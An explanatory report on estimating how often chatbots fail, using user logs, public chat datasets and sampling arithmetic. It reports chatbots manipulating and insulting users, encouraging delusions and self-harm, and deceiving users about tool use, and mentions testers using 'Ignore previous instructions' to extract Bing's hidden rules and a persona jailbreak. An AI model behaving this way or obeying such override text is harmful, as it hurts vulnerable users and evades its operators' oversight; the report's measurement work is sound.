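# Measuring Typical and Adversarial Chatbot Behaviour from User Interaction Logs

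## What chatbot logs record and why memorable transcripts mislead

A chatbot log is the stored record of what users typed to a chatbot and what it replied. The companies that run chatbots hold logs of millions of conversations, and researchers use them to estimate how often a chatbot gives a harmful, false or otherwise unacceptable reply. This is hard to estimate because some failures occur in everyday use and others only when a user tries to cause them. Most people see only the transcripts and screenshots that other users chose to post, which tend to show unusual conversations.

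Bing Chat is an early and well-documented case. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chat mode built on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Alarming transcripts spread within days. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), an NPR story, reports that the chatbot called Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press technology reporter, short and ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published the transcript of a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot took the name Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. His column also ran in The Irish Times as *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (2023).

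Microsoft responded in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which attributed the trouble to "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions". In such sessions, the company wrote, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and a user could provoke it into a tone its designers had not intended. The company added that provoking that tone took a lot of prompting, so most users would never run into the problem. Shortly afterwards, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day. To justify the cap, the company reported that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

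These figures show that very long conversations were rare and that a cap would inconvenience few people. They don't show how often the chatbot failed at 50 messages or any other length. To show that length caused the failures, Microsoft would have had to publish how many short and long conversations there were and how many of each contained a bad reply, but it published neither count.

The figures are also hard to compare, because Microsoft gave its explanation in questions, its cap in turns and the 1% in messages. Fifty messages make 25 turns if Microsoft counted messages from both sides, or 50 if it counted only the user's. Both are well above 15 questions, so at least 1% of conversations, and possibly several times that, were in the range that Microsoft itself called risky. Short conversations had problems too. The Associated Press got defensive replies after only a handful of questions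 about the chatbot's past mistakes.

Microsoft raised the cap to six turns in less than a week. Its post announcing the change, *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, described the cap as a response to "a handful of cases". By June 2023, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), users could take 30 turns in one conversation, twice the length at which Microsoft had reported problems. The model may have improved enough by then to justify the higher limit, but readers of the three posts could not check, because none of them gives a failure rate from before the cap to compare with a later one.

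### What a log holds, and the terms for counting in it

At minimum, a log is a list of messages in order, each with a time, an author label, and identifiers that tie it to a conversation and an account. A company's own log may also hold things the user never sees: the model version, the hidden instructions it ran under, its calls to tools such as web search, and the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. The reasoning text can be decisive in judging a model's behaviour, but outside researchers cannot normally get it. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave this text to the automated graders that looked for misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use.

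What the user saw can also differ from what the model wrote. Roose reports that Bing typed out a wish to engineer a deadly virus or obtain nuclear access codes, and that a safety filter then replaced the message with a generic error. Anyone counting failures needs to know whether the log keeps the deleted text, the error message, or both. No log records the user's purpose or what the user did after closing the window. An analyst has to infer the purpose from the text.

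A few terms will recur. A *turn* is one user message together with the chatbot's reply to it, which is also how Microsoft defined it for the cap. A *conversation* is all the turns in one chat thread, from the first message to the last. *Production traffic* is the conversations that real users have with a released chatbot, as opposed to tests that its developers run. (The Bing preview sits awkwardly here: the users were real, but they had joined a waiting list to try something new, and people who do that may well push harder than later users would.)

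A *failure* is a reply that breaks a written standard. Researchers have to set that standard before they start counting, because a standard written after seeing the worst transcripts will tend to describe those transcripts. Microsoft's phrase for the bad Bing replies, "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone", is too vague to use as a standard, because two readers could apply it to the same reply and disagree.

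*Prevalence* is the share of all units in which a failure occurs, where the unit may be a turn, a conversation or a user. A *conditional failure rate* is the share of failures within one kind of conversation. The two kinds that matter most here are the *adversarial conversation*, in which the user deliberately tries to make the chatbot fail, and the *ordinary conversation*, in which the user does not, whatever the topic or the user's state of mind. Invented figures show how the rates fit together:

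| Kind of conversation | Conversations | Containing a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 100,000 | 299 | 0.3% |

The bottom rate is the prevalence, and the two above it are conditional failure rates. Prevalence is their average, weighted by how common each kind of conversation is:

prevalence = (ordinary rate × ordinary share) + (adversarial rate × adversarial share)

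Prevalence can therefore change without any change in the chatbot. If adversarial conversations rise from 1% to 2% of the total, perhaps because a jailbreak has become popular, the same chatbot fails in 498 of 100,000 conversations instead of 299. Prevalence rises by two thirds, but an ordinary user is no worse off. In the original table, adversarial conversations are 1% of the traffic but produce two thirds of the failures, so even a complete and accurate collection of failed conversations would give a poor picture of ordinary use.

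### Two questions, and which one a transcript can answer

People who argue over a case like Bing's often have different questions in mind. Some are asking how often the chatbot fails in use, and others whether anyone can make it fail. Williams and colleagues make much the same distinction about the prerelease tests that companies run, which are supposed to both stress the model in very rare situations and indicate how often it will misbehave after release. Prompts that developers picked for being difficult or adversarial work well for stress-testing but provide limited evidence about frequency.

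A posted transcript is like a stress test with one result. If it is genuine, it proves that the model could produce that reply, in that version and on that day. One example is enough, however many other conversations are uneventful. Roose's column was good evidence in this sense. But readers can't always be sure that a transcript is genuine. When Fortune (2023) covered the first Bing screenshots, it described conversations that users had "allegedly" shared. Usually only the company can check a transcript against the log.

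On frequency a transcript gives almost nothing, and the reason is arithmetical. The number of failures that the public sees is a product:

posted failures = conversations × prevalence × share of failures that users post

Suppose a chatbot has held a million conversations and ten alarming transcripts circulate. If users post one failed conversation in ten, there were 100 failures, a prevalence of 0.01%. If they post one in ten thousand, there were 100,000 failures, a prevalence of 10%. The ten transcripts are equally compatible with both rates. Outsiders seldom know the number of conversations, and nobody knows what share of failures users post.

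Companies face the same difficulty when they argue that failures are rare. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the bad Bing cases were "literally a handful of examples" among what had grown to a million tester previews. GBH's report of the remark gives no further figures. Mehdi compared the failures Microsoft knew about with the size of the tester programme, but a failure rate is all failures divided by all conversations. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* cites complaints on a Microsoft support forum, where a company representative had not understood what one user was describing. Parakhin later acknowledged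 that his team had missed some cases.

*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, cites earlier research showing that novelty and strong emotion drive what people share. Posts about programming with ChatGPT became less frequent over the three years, probably because it was no longer novel or because its enthusiasts had moved to other forums. The number of posts about a use therefore reflects how surprising people find it at least as much as how common it is. Post counts can still give early warning of a problem. Posts about emotional attachment to the chatbot began to rise in May 2024, and the study's method would have flagged the rise by October of that year, well before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

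Some communities also reward bad behaviour by the chatbot. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots from Reddit. An automated moderation tool scored 26.78% of the excerpts as containing extremely harmful content from the user or the chatbot. *Illusions of Intimacy* warns that the material over-represents extreme exchanges, so this figure should not be quoted as the rate at which companion chats turn harmful. Humour and entertainment was the most prominent theme in forum members' responses to the harmful excerpts. Users who expect that reaction have a reason to provoke shocking replies.

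Posted excerpts in the same collection show only a small part of the conversation. The median excerpt had five message bubbles, counting both speakers. Chu and colleagues report that users crossed the threshold for harmful language first more often than chatbots did. But the first harmful message in an excerpt may not be the first in the conversation. Earlier messages left out of the excerpt might show that the chatbot used harmful language first, or that the user had asked for a horror story.

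A screenshot also doesn't show how many times the user tried the prompt. Most chatbots will answer the same prompt differently on another attempt, and the user chooses which answer to keep. If a prompt produces a failure 5% of the time, a user who tries it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.95²⁰, if the attempts are independent). A screenshot of that failure looks the same as one from a prompt that fails every time.

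Selection can favour good conversations as well as bad ones, depending on the channel, so an analyst cannot apply one general correction for "posting bias". *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that users had made public through share links, warns that people probably share the ones they consider appropriate or valuable. *WildChat* (2024), a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from a free and anonymous service, may lean towards toxic content because anonymity attracts people who want to say things they would not say under an account.

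### Who produces the extreme transcripts

Some users probe chatbots on purpose. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes how early Bing testers extracted the chatbot's confidential rules and code name by typing commands such as "Ignore previous instructions". *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) studies people who attack language models this way and characterises the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious, driven by curiosity, fun and some concern about the harm the models could do. "Adversarial" therefore describes what a user is trying to get from the chatbot and implies no judgement of their character.

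Roose was probing too, at least for the first hour. He writes that he "pushed Bing's AI out of its comfort zone" to test its limits, and that most people would not use it that way. But by his account, the chatbot declared its love unprompted and continued while he tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then made more declarations of love. A single label for the whole conversation hides the shift from testing the chatbot's limits to trying to change the subject.

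Other users encounter failures during routine tasks, without trying to test the chatbot's limits. Some Bing testers only wanted film times or the date. Fortune (2023), in a report published three days after its first, described the chatbot assuring testers that the year was 2022 and telling those who corrected it to change their attitude. Such a failure makes a less gripping transcript than Roose's, but it is more worrying for the failure rate in ordinary use because so many people ask such questions.

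The remaining group is vulnerable people in long, sincere conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 19 chat logs that users or their relatives handed over after an experience they reported as psychologically harmful. In all of them the user showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged or helped to build. In a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built on the transcripts of 18 users who reported such spirals, found that current chatbots still show the behaviours associated with them. Neither source can show how common these spirals are, because researchers received the logs only as a result of the reported harm. They do show that the group exists and that its conversations can go badly wrong without anyone intending it.

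In a transcript, these conversations can look a lot like probing. They are long, they stray far from search queries and homework, and the user may repeatedly press the chatbot about its feelings or its secret knowledge. Microsoft's account of the Bing failures shows how easily the two can be confused. In its first post, the company described users who "prompted/provoked" the model, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose about what happens when people try to "tease it down a hallucinatory path". Someone in a delusional spiral goes down the same path without meaning to tease the model. By the definition above, that conversation is ordinary, and any failures in it count toward the ordinary rate.

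The invented table can show how misclassifying conversations distorts the results. Suppose 200 of the 99,000 ordinary conversations were long, sincere ones with vulnerable users, and 40 of these contained a failure. An analyst who mistakes all 200 for probing moves them to the adversarial row. The adversarial rate stays at 20% (240 out of 1,200) and prevalence stays at 0.3%, but the ordinary rate falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. The chatbot then looks 40% safer for people who use it in good faith, because the analyst has removed the conversations of the users it was hurting most.

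## Conversation length, content and the unit to count

A chatbot has fifty times as many chances to fail in a 100-turn conversation as in a two-turn one. To turn a count of failures into a rate, researchers therefore need to know how long real conversations are and what people use them for. Microsoft's figure for long Bing conversations covers only one product at one point in time. Researchers outside the chatbot companies rely heavily on four public collections: WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and ShareChat.

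### How four public collections came about

The WildChat team ran two free chatbots, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host AI demonstrations. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing to let the team publish the conversations. The team collected just over a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. In *WildChat*, they acknowledge that most visitors probably came from the IT community and that links to the service had spread through several Reddit forums.

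*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes a million conversations with 25 models, which the team collected on its own website between April and August 2023. Visitors could chat with one model or with two side by side, and the site's Chatbot Arena published a ranking of the models to keep people coming back. The team says most users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models.

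ShareGPT began as a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link. Its December 2022 launch message, reproduced in *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, included the line "Share your wildest ChatGPT conversations with one click." The ShareChat team searched the Internet Archive for links that users had made with the built-in share buttons of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and the search service Perplexity. The conversations date from April 2023 to October 2025.

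| Collection | Source of conversations | Conversations | Mean turns | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free anonymous chatbot | 1,039,785 | 2.54 | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Model-testing site | 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareGPT | Link-sharing extension | 94,145 | 3.51 | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| ShareChat | Public share links | 142,808 | 4.62 | 2.9% | 3.2% |

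The last two columns give the share of individual messages that OpenAI's moderation tool marked as toxic. The tool is a classifier for sexual, violent, hateful and similar content. The first three rows come from *WildChat* and the fourth from *ShareChat*.

The averages don't show how skewed conversation length is. About 59% of WildChat conversations have a single turn, and only 3.7% go beyond ten. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that users sent nothing but a greeting in 3% of a random sample of roughly 100,000 conversations.

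Readers comparing conversation lengths across papers need to check what each paper counts as a turn. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) gives a median of two turns for both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, while *ShareChat* gives a median of one. *ThoughtTrace* appears to count the user's message and the reply separately, which would explain the difference. Its own conversations, with a reported median of eight turns, would then have a median of four by *ShareChat*'s count. *ThoughtTrace* also argues that people increasingly use chatbots for long tasks such as iterative coding and research. If so, collections from 2023 understate the length of conversations today.

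A newer release of WildChat has a lower average conversation length, but this is weak evidence that people's chats became shorter. ShareChat's comparison table lists the release at 3.2 million conversations with a mean of 1.61 turns. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and user addresses late in the data. It attributes much of this to non-conversational activity and uses no data from after August 2024.

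ShareGPT has a much heavier tail of long conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), which counts single messages, reports that 27.7% of ShareGPT conversations end within two messages and 65.5% within ten. About a third run past five turns, and some exceed 700 messages. These shares imply a mean above the 3.51 turns in the table, so the two papers probably used different copies of the collection. The study used a standard outlier rule to drop 8,412 abnormally long conversations from its charts. This is harmless in a chart of typical lengths, but in a failure count the same rule would discard nearly a tenth of the conversations, including those with the most opportunities for failure.

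ShareGPT asked users for their "wildest" conversations, but it has the lowest toxicity rates of the four datasets in the table. Users may have taken "wildest" to mean funny or impressive. They may also have been reluctant to share sexual material through a link that other people could open. Sexual material accounts for 88.5% of the toxic user messages in WildChat, which offered anonymity and has the highest toxicity rates in the table.

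Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. The WildChat team calculated the LMSYS rates from a random sample of 1,000 conversations. Zheng and colleagues ran the moderation tool on the full million and found at least one flagged message in 5.4% of conversations. They also found that the tool flagged at least one user message in 3% of conversations with Vicuna-13B, the most used model on their site, but in 23% of those with the larger Vicuna-33B. The two models probably attracted different people, or the same people for different purposes.

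A single average can also combine several versions of a model. In April and May 2023, WildChat's chatbots produced toxic replies at a higher rate than users sent toxic messages. The chatbots' rate then dropped sharply, which WildChat attributes mainly to a model update that OpenAI released on 27 June. None of these percentages is a failure rate, because a moderation tool may flag a reply that a written standard would allow, such as a violent scene in a novel, and won't flag a false claim stated confidently.

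### What people talk about

How logs are collected affects their topics at least as much as their toxicity. The WildChat team classified the opening prompts from a sample of its English conversations and put 61.9% under creative writing or help with writing, and 6.7% under coding. Zheng and colleagues grouped the prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity. Five clusters concerned coding and software, and three concerned unsafe topics. Two others contained so many near-identical prompts that the team suspected they were submitted in batches by scripts. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both collections, identifies a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A small number of enthusiasts, or one person with a script, could produce clusters like these.

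The companies' own studies draw on far broader traffic. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million messages from consumer accounts, dated May 2024 to June 2025. In the most recent figures, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, writing 24% and seeking information 24%. A year earlier, writing was at 36% and seeking information at 14%, so topic shares go out of date quickly. Computer programming accounted for 4.2% of messages over the whole period. Fiction was the least requested kind of writing.

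ShareChat uses a similar set of topics, which allows a rough comparison for the same product. Seeking information makes up 34.2% of the messages in its shared ChatGPT conversations, and writing only 10 or 11%. Part of the gap may come from the classifiers, since ShareChat's classifier agreed with human labels 82% of the time, and from the periods, which overlap only partly. But people are probably also more willing to share an interesting answer than a redrafted email. An analyst who estimated ChatGPT's failures from shared links would undercount failures in editing and drafting.

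The March edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a recurring study of how people use Claude, found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai. The Decoder reports that the earlier figure was 24% and that coding was still the top application, at 35%. Chatterji and colleagues compare their figure of 4.2% for coding with an earlier Anthropic figure of 33%. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to a different denominator, because Anthropic had counted only conversations that might relate to an occupation. Anthropic had also counted conversations, while OpenAI counted messages.

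Newer reports from OpenAI and Anthropic still use different units. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the ChatGPT series to September 2026 and still samples messages. It leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent, and OpenAI says this probably understates business and technical use. Anthropic's June 2026 report labels the output of each conversation and reports chat separately from Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks.

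Even a topic with a small share of messages, such as emotional use, can contribute many failures to a count. Only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concerned games and role play. But users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million. A ranking compiled from Reddit, Quora and online articles had put therapy and companionship first among all uses, but Chatterji and colleagues think this is because the sample was unrepresentative.

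Classifiers are also unreliable on this kind of message. A separate study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), looked at conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its intent classifier used the label "expressing" for conversations in which the user voiced views or feelings without asking for anything, and human checks supported that label only 35% of the time. The small shares are therefore uncertain even when the sample is huge.

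### Turns, conversations, users and weeks

The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the question. A company can use the rate per turn to see how often its chatbot gives a bad reply. The rate per conversation is closer to what a user wants to know when opening a new chat. Some failures can only be recognised across a whole conversation. In a delusional spiral, for instance, each reply may look like mild encouragement, and the harm builds up over dozens of them.

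The arithmetic for a user who retries one prompt also links the turn rate to the conversation rate. If each reply independently fails with probability *p*, all *n* replies in a conversation are acceptable with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.01%, a ten-turn conversation has a 0.1% chance of containing a failure, almost exactly ten times *p*. Multiplying *p* by the number of turns overstates this chance once failures become common. With *p* at 1% and 100 turns, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some conversations contain more than one.

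The conversation is a somewhat arbitrary unit because users decide where one ends. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* suggests that the 700-message threads in ShareGPT come from people who never clicked "new chat" when they changed topic. Suppose someone asks 100 unrelated questions, each with a 1% chance of a bad answer. A single thread of all 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad answer, while each of ten threads of ten has a 9.6% chance, even though the user's experience is the same.

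Counting users avoids this problem but requires a way to recognise them. Researchers working with WildChat have only a scrambled version of each visitor's internet address, which several people may share and one person may change. Activity is also very uneven. Before analysing the enlarged WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* removed 3,099 addresses (about 0.2% of the total) that accounted for 677,000 conversations (21%). Those addresses would have had a fifth of the weight in a rate per conversation but almost none in a rate per user.

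A rate per user also needs a time limit, since anyone who uses a chatbot for long enough will eventually see a failure. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025 about 700 million ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. Suppose every user sent exactly that many and every reply had an independent 0.01% chance of failing. About 0.26% of users, or 1.8 million people, would see a failure in any given week, and 12.5% would see one over a year. Measuring failures per *user-week*, which is one user's activity over seven days, keeps the period fixed so that the rate for March can be compared with the rate for June.

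Real failures are not independent. Before each reply, the model reads the earlier conversation, including its own mistakes, and may build on them. Users also stay on the topic that caused the trouble. This is clearest with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. *WildChat* reproduces one that tells the chatbot to adopt an unrestricted persona for the rest of the conversation, so one success makes the next more likely. Failures are also linked across conversations, because only 211 users account for this prompt's 3,903 occurrences. *ShareChat* finds that more toxic users get more toxic replies on all five platforms, with rank correlations between 0.45 and 0.66 (1 would be a perfect match).

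Dependence of this kind can greatly change the conversation rate without changing the turn rate. If ten conversations of 100 turns each contain ten failures in total, the turn rate is 1%. The conversation rate is 100% if every conversation contains one failure, but 10% if a single conversation contains all ten. The formula's 63% lies between these extremes, and the actual rate can only be found by counting the conversations that contain a failure.

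### How sampling turns favours long conversations

The choice of unit affects the results, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations shows. Most are short and almost free of failures, but ten are very long and have a hundred times as many failures per turn.

| Turns in conversation | Conversations | Total turns | Failure rate per turn | Expected failed turns | Expected conversations with a failure |
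|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 1,800 | 0.01% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 10.00 | 6.34 |
| All | 1,000 | 3,700 | 0.28% | 10.27 | 6.61 |

The last column shows the result of the formula for each row. Failures occur in about 0.28% of turns, 0.66% of conversations and 63% of the longest conversations. All three figures describe the same chatbot in the same period, and any of them could be truthfully reported to the public.

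The longest conversations, at 100 turns each, are 1% of the total but contain 27% of the turns. An analyst who picks turns at random is therefore much more likely to land in one of them than an analyst who picks conversations at random, because a conversation with 100 turns has 100 ways of being picked. Statisticians call this *length-biased sampling*. The average conversation here has 3.7 turns, but the average turn comes from a conversation of about 30.

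Sampling turns is the right way to estimate the turn rate, but it overrepresents long conversations. An analyst would be wrong to describe the sampled turns as typical conversations, or to report that a quarter of conversations are very long. Weighting each sampled turn by one over the number of turns in its conversation removes this bias and returns the longest conversations to 1% of the total.

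The opposite mistake is to draw conversations at random, take one turn from each and report the result as a turn rate. In the example this gives 0.02%, about a fourteenth of the true rate, because the long conversations contribute 1% of the sampled turns but 27% of all turns. To recover the turn rate, the analyst has to weight each sampled turn by the number of turns in its conversation.

The main sample in Chatterji and colleagues has this design. The team drew conversations with equal probability, took one message from each and reweighted the sample to match the total number of messages sent each day. As described, the reweighting accounts for busy and quiet days but leaves messages from long conversations underrepresented within each day. The published topic shares may therefore be closer to shares of conversations than of messages. The difference may be slight for topics, but it could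 be as large as in the example for failures that concentrate in long conversations.

The same study drew two further samples from a group of about 130,000 users. One represents users in proportion to the number of messages they sent, and the other includes at most six messages per user so that heavy users don't dominate. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which looks for failures in WildChat, drew 100,000 conversations at random from those left after its exclusions, so a one-turn conversation was as likely to be selected as a 200-turn one.

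Using an average rate in the formula doesn't solve these problems. With the overall turn rate of 0.28%, the formula predicts a failure in 24% of the 100-turn conversations, but the true figure is 63%. For the two-turn conversations, it predicts 0.55%, but the true figure is 0.02%. Across all 1,000 conversations, it predicts 0.99% instead of 0.66%. The formula needs a separate rate for each kind of conversation, which the analyst can only get by examining enough long ones.

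### Does length cause failures?

The example doesn't show why the long conversations go wrong so often. The chatbot's behaviour may get worse as a conversation grows, which was Microsoft's explanation for Bing. Or people who talk for 100 turns may differ from other users from the start, both in what they ask and in how persistently they press the chatbot.

Plotting the failure rate against the turn number can't separate these explanations. In the example, all 1,000 conversations are running on the first turn, and the failure rate is 0.02%. By the third turn only the 100 longer ones remain, and the rate is 0.11%. From the eleventh turn onwards it is 1%. The rate stayed constant within each conversation, but the chart would show it rising fiftyfold because the short conversations, which had a low failure rate, dropped out.

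There is some evidence that conversation length itself affects how chatbots behave. *ShareChat* cites *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) for the finding that even leading models become less reliable when a user refines instructions over several turns. Later requests in such conversations depend on earlier ones, so a 100-turn thread of unrelated questions might not reduce reliability in the same way.

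Other results suggest that problems do not simply increase with conversation length. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that adversarial and explicit prompts tend to come early. People who visit a site to test a model often start with the test. In such data, the first turns could easily have a higher failure rate than later ones, even if the chatbot becomes less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

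Differences between products can reverse the apparent effect of conversation length. ShareChat used a model to judge whether each of a user's requests had received a complete answer. Perplexity had the shortest conversations, at 1.41 turns on average, and the lowest share of complete answers, at 67%. ChatGPT had the longest conversations, at 5.28 turns, and 83% of its answers were complete. This difference is more likely to come from how people use the products than from conversation length, since people use a search service for quick lookups, where an answer is often only a step towards something else. Pooling the five services could therefore make it look as though longer conversations go better.

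Results for long conversations also depend on which users stay. Anthropic's March report found that people who had used Claude for longer were more likely to get successful responses. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the advantage of those with six months or more of experience persisted after controls for task, model, country and use case. Similar selection could occur within a chat, although these findings concern months of use rather than turns in a conversation. Skilled users may continue because the chatbot is helping them while frustrated users leave, which would make the chatbot look better in long conversations than it is. Selection has the opposite effect in a delusional spiral, where the user may continue precisely because the chatbot keeps agreeing.

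The early turns of conversations that later became long can help separate the effect of length from that of the user or topic. If the first ten turns already fail at 1%, the user or topic is the more likely cause, whereas a rate that starts at 0.01% and rises would suggest length. The comparison takes a lot of data, since the ten long conversations in the example have only 100 early turns, in which a 1% failure rate would produce one expected failure. More data also won't correct for bad replies that keep the user talking. Early failures then help make the conversation long, so long conversations will show high early failure rates for a reason unrelated to who the user was at the outset.

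An experiment avoids that problem. The analyst takes a message from late in a real conversation and has the model answer it twice, once with the full history and once with some of the history removed. The user and the message are the same both times, so any difference in the failure rate comes from the history. But late messages often mean nothing on their own. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who types "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. Without the history, the model has to guess what the message means and may fail for that reason. The analyst could instead replace the history with a short, accurate summary, to measure the effect of a long transcript compared with a short one that contains the same facts.

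## Drawing a sample that represents real use

ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a day, so even OpenAI has to estimate failure rates from a sample. Before drawing one, the analyst should write down the *population*, which is the full set of turns, conversations or users that the rate is meant to describe. The description should be specific enough that a reader can tell whether a missing conversation matters, such as "all turns in ChatGPT's consumer apps in March 2026" rather than "how ChatGPT behaves".

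### The sampling frame and its exclusions

The *sampling frame* is the set of conversations from which the analyst can actually draw, after all exclusions. It is nearly always smaller than the population. Williams and colleagues, whose study replays real conversations with a new model to forecast its failure rates, list their exclusions in some detail. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and left out:

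- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history
- employee traffic
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version sold to large organisations
- the API, through which developers build OpenAI's models into their own products
- Codex
- conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process.

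They also kept only conversations with "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer.

How much an exclusion distorts the rate depends on its size and on how different the missing conversations are:

bias = excluded share × (failure rate in the frame − failure rate among the excluded)

Suppose the sampling frame omits 20% of all conversations, and failures occur in 0.1% of the conversations it includes and 0.3% of those it omits. The true failure rate is 0.14%, so the rate in the frame is more than a quarter too low. A sample ten times as large from the same frame would reduce random error but leave this bias unchanged.

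Researchers can only make an informed guess about which way most of these exclusions bias the sample. People who opt out or open a Temporary Chat may have something sensitive to discuss, such as an illness, a debt or a plan to break the law. Excluding them could hide failures in both sincere and adversarial conversations. But some people opt out on principle and use the chatbot for ordinary requests, such as recipes.

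Removing OpenAI's employees from the sample should bring the measured rate closer to what the public experiences, since staff presumably test the product more than the public does. Enterprise users probably attempt fewer jailbreaks than other people, at least on an employer's account, so leaving them out would raise both the adversarial share of the remaining traffic and the prevalence of disallowed content. But it could lower the measured rate of a failure such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, since office work involves more tasks that the model could leave unfinished.

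API traffic could raise or lower the rate substantially. It includes scripts that sort invoices, which give the model few opportunities to reply harmfully, and companion apps whose developers instruct the model to act as a romantic partner. Codex differs mainly in how much work each request involves. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the model could misreport the result of any of them. Researchers therefore can't use the rate of lying about tools in chat as the rate for coding.

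The sample excludes conversations with attachments, so it has none in which the model misreads an uploaded contract or invents a figure from a spreadsheet. Restricting the sample to Thinking models probably favours harder questions, and may miss many people who chat for company and are content with a faster model. Missing them would matter when measuring a failure such as encouraging emotional dependence.

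A sampling frame that suits one question may be wrong for another, even at the same company. *How People Use ChatGPT* excluded users who had opted out, gave their age as under 18, or were logged out, as well as deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may do little harm in a study of topics, but in a failure count, dropping banned accounts would remove many of the people most determined to make the chatbot fail, and dropping deleted conversations could remove some that upset the user.

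Readers can judge exclusions better if they know how much traffic remains. Meta estimates the share of content views on Facebook and Instagram that break its rules, and states that the surfaces it samples account for more than 90% of views, excluding private messages. If the failure rate in the missing part were ten times the measured rate, the overall rate would be 1.9 times the measured rate at 90% coverage and 5.5 times at 50% coverage. Williams and colleagues warn that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic, but they don't say how much of the total that is.

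### Choosing the time window

The analyst must also choose which weeks to sample. Williams and colleagues sampled GPT-5 conversations from 14 weeks between August and November 2025, but GPT-5.4 conversations from only two weeks in March 2026. The GPT-5.4 sample began seven days after the model's release. Such a delay is useful because it leaves out the first rush of people trying the new model, who may test its limits more than later users do.

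The team also compared how much failure rates varied from week to week under the same model with how much they changed from one model to the next. For the median failure category, the variation within one model's deployment was larger than the change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the change between deployments was larger, so the biggest shifts came with new models. The team excluded GPT-5.4 from this comparison because its data covered too little of its time in use.

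This finding doesn't show that user behaviour matters more than the model, because the product also changed during these deployments. OpenAI updated the system prompt (the hidden instructions the model runs under) and made other adjustments. Some of the variation may also be sampling noise. The study lists about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from samples of that size, with one graded reply per conversation, a failure with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear once or twice in a typical week, and could easily be absent one week and appear three times the next.

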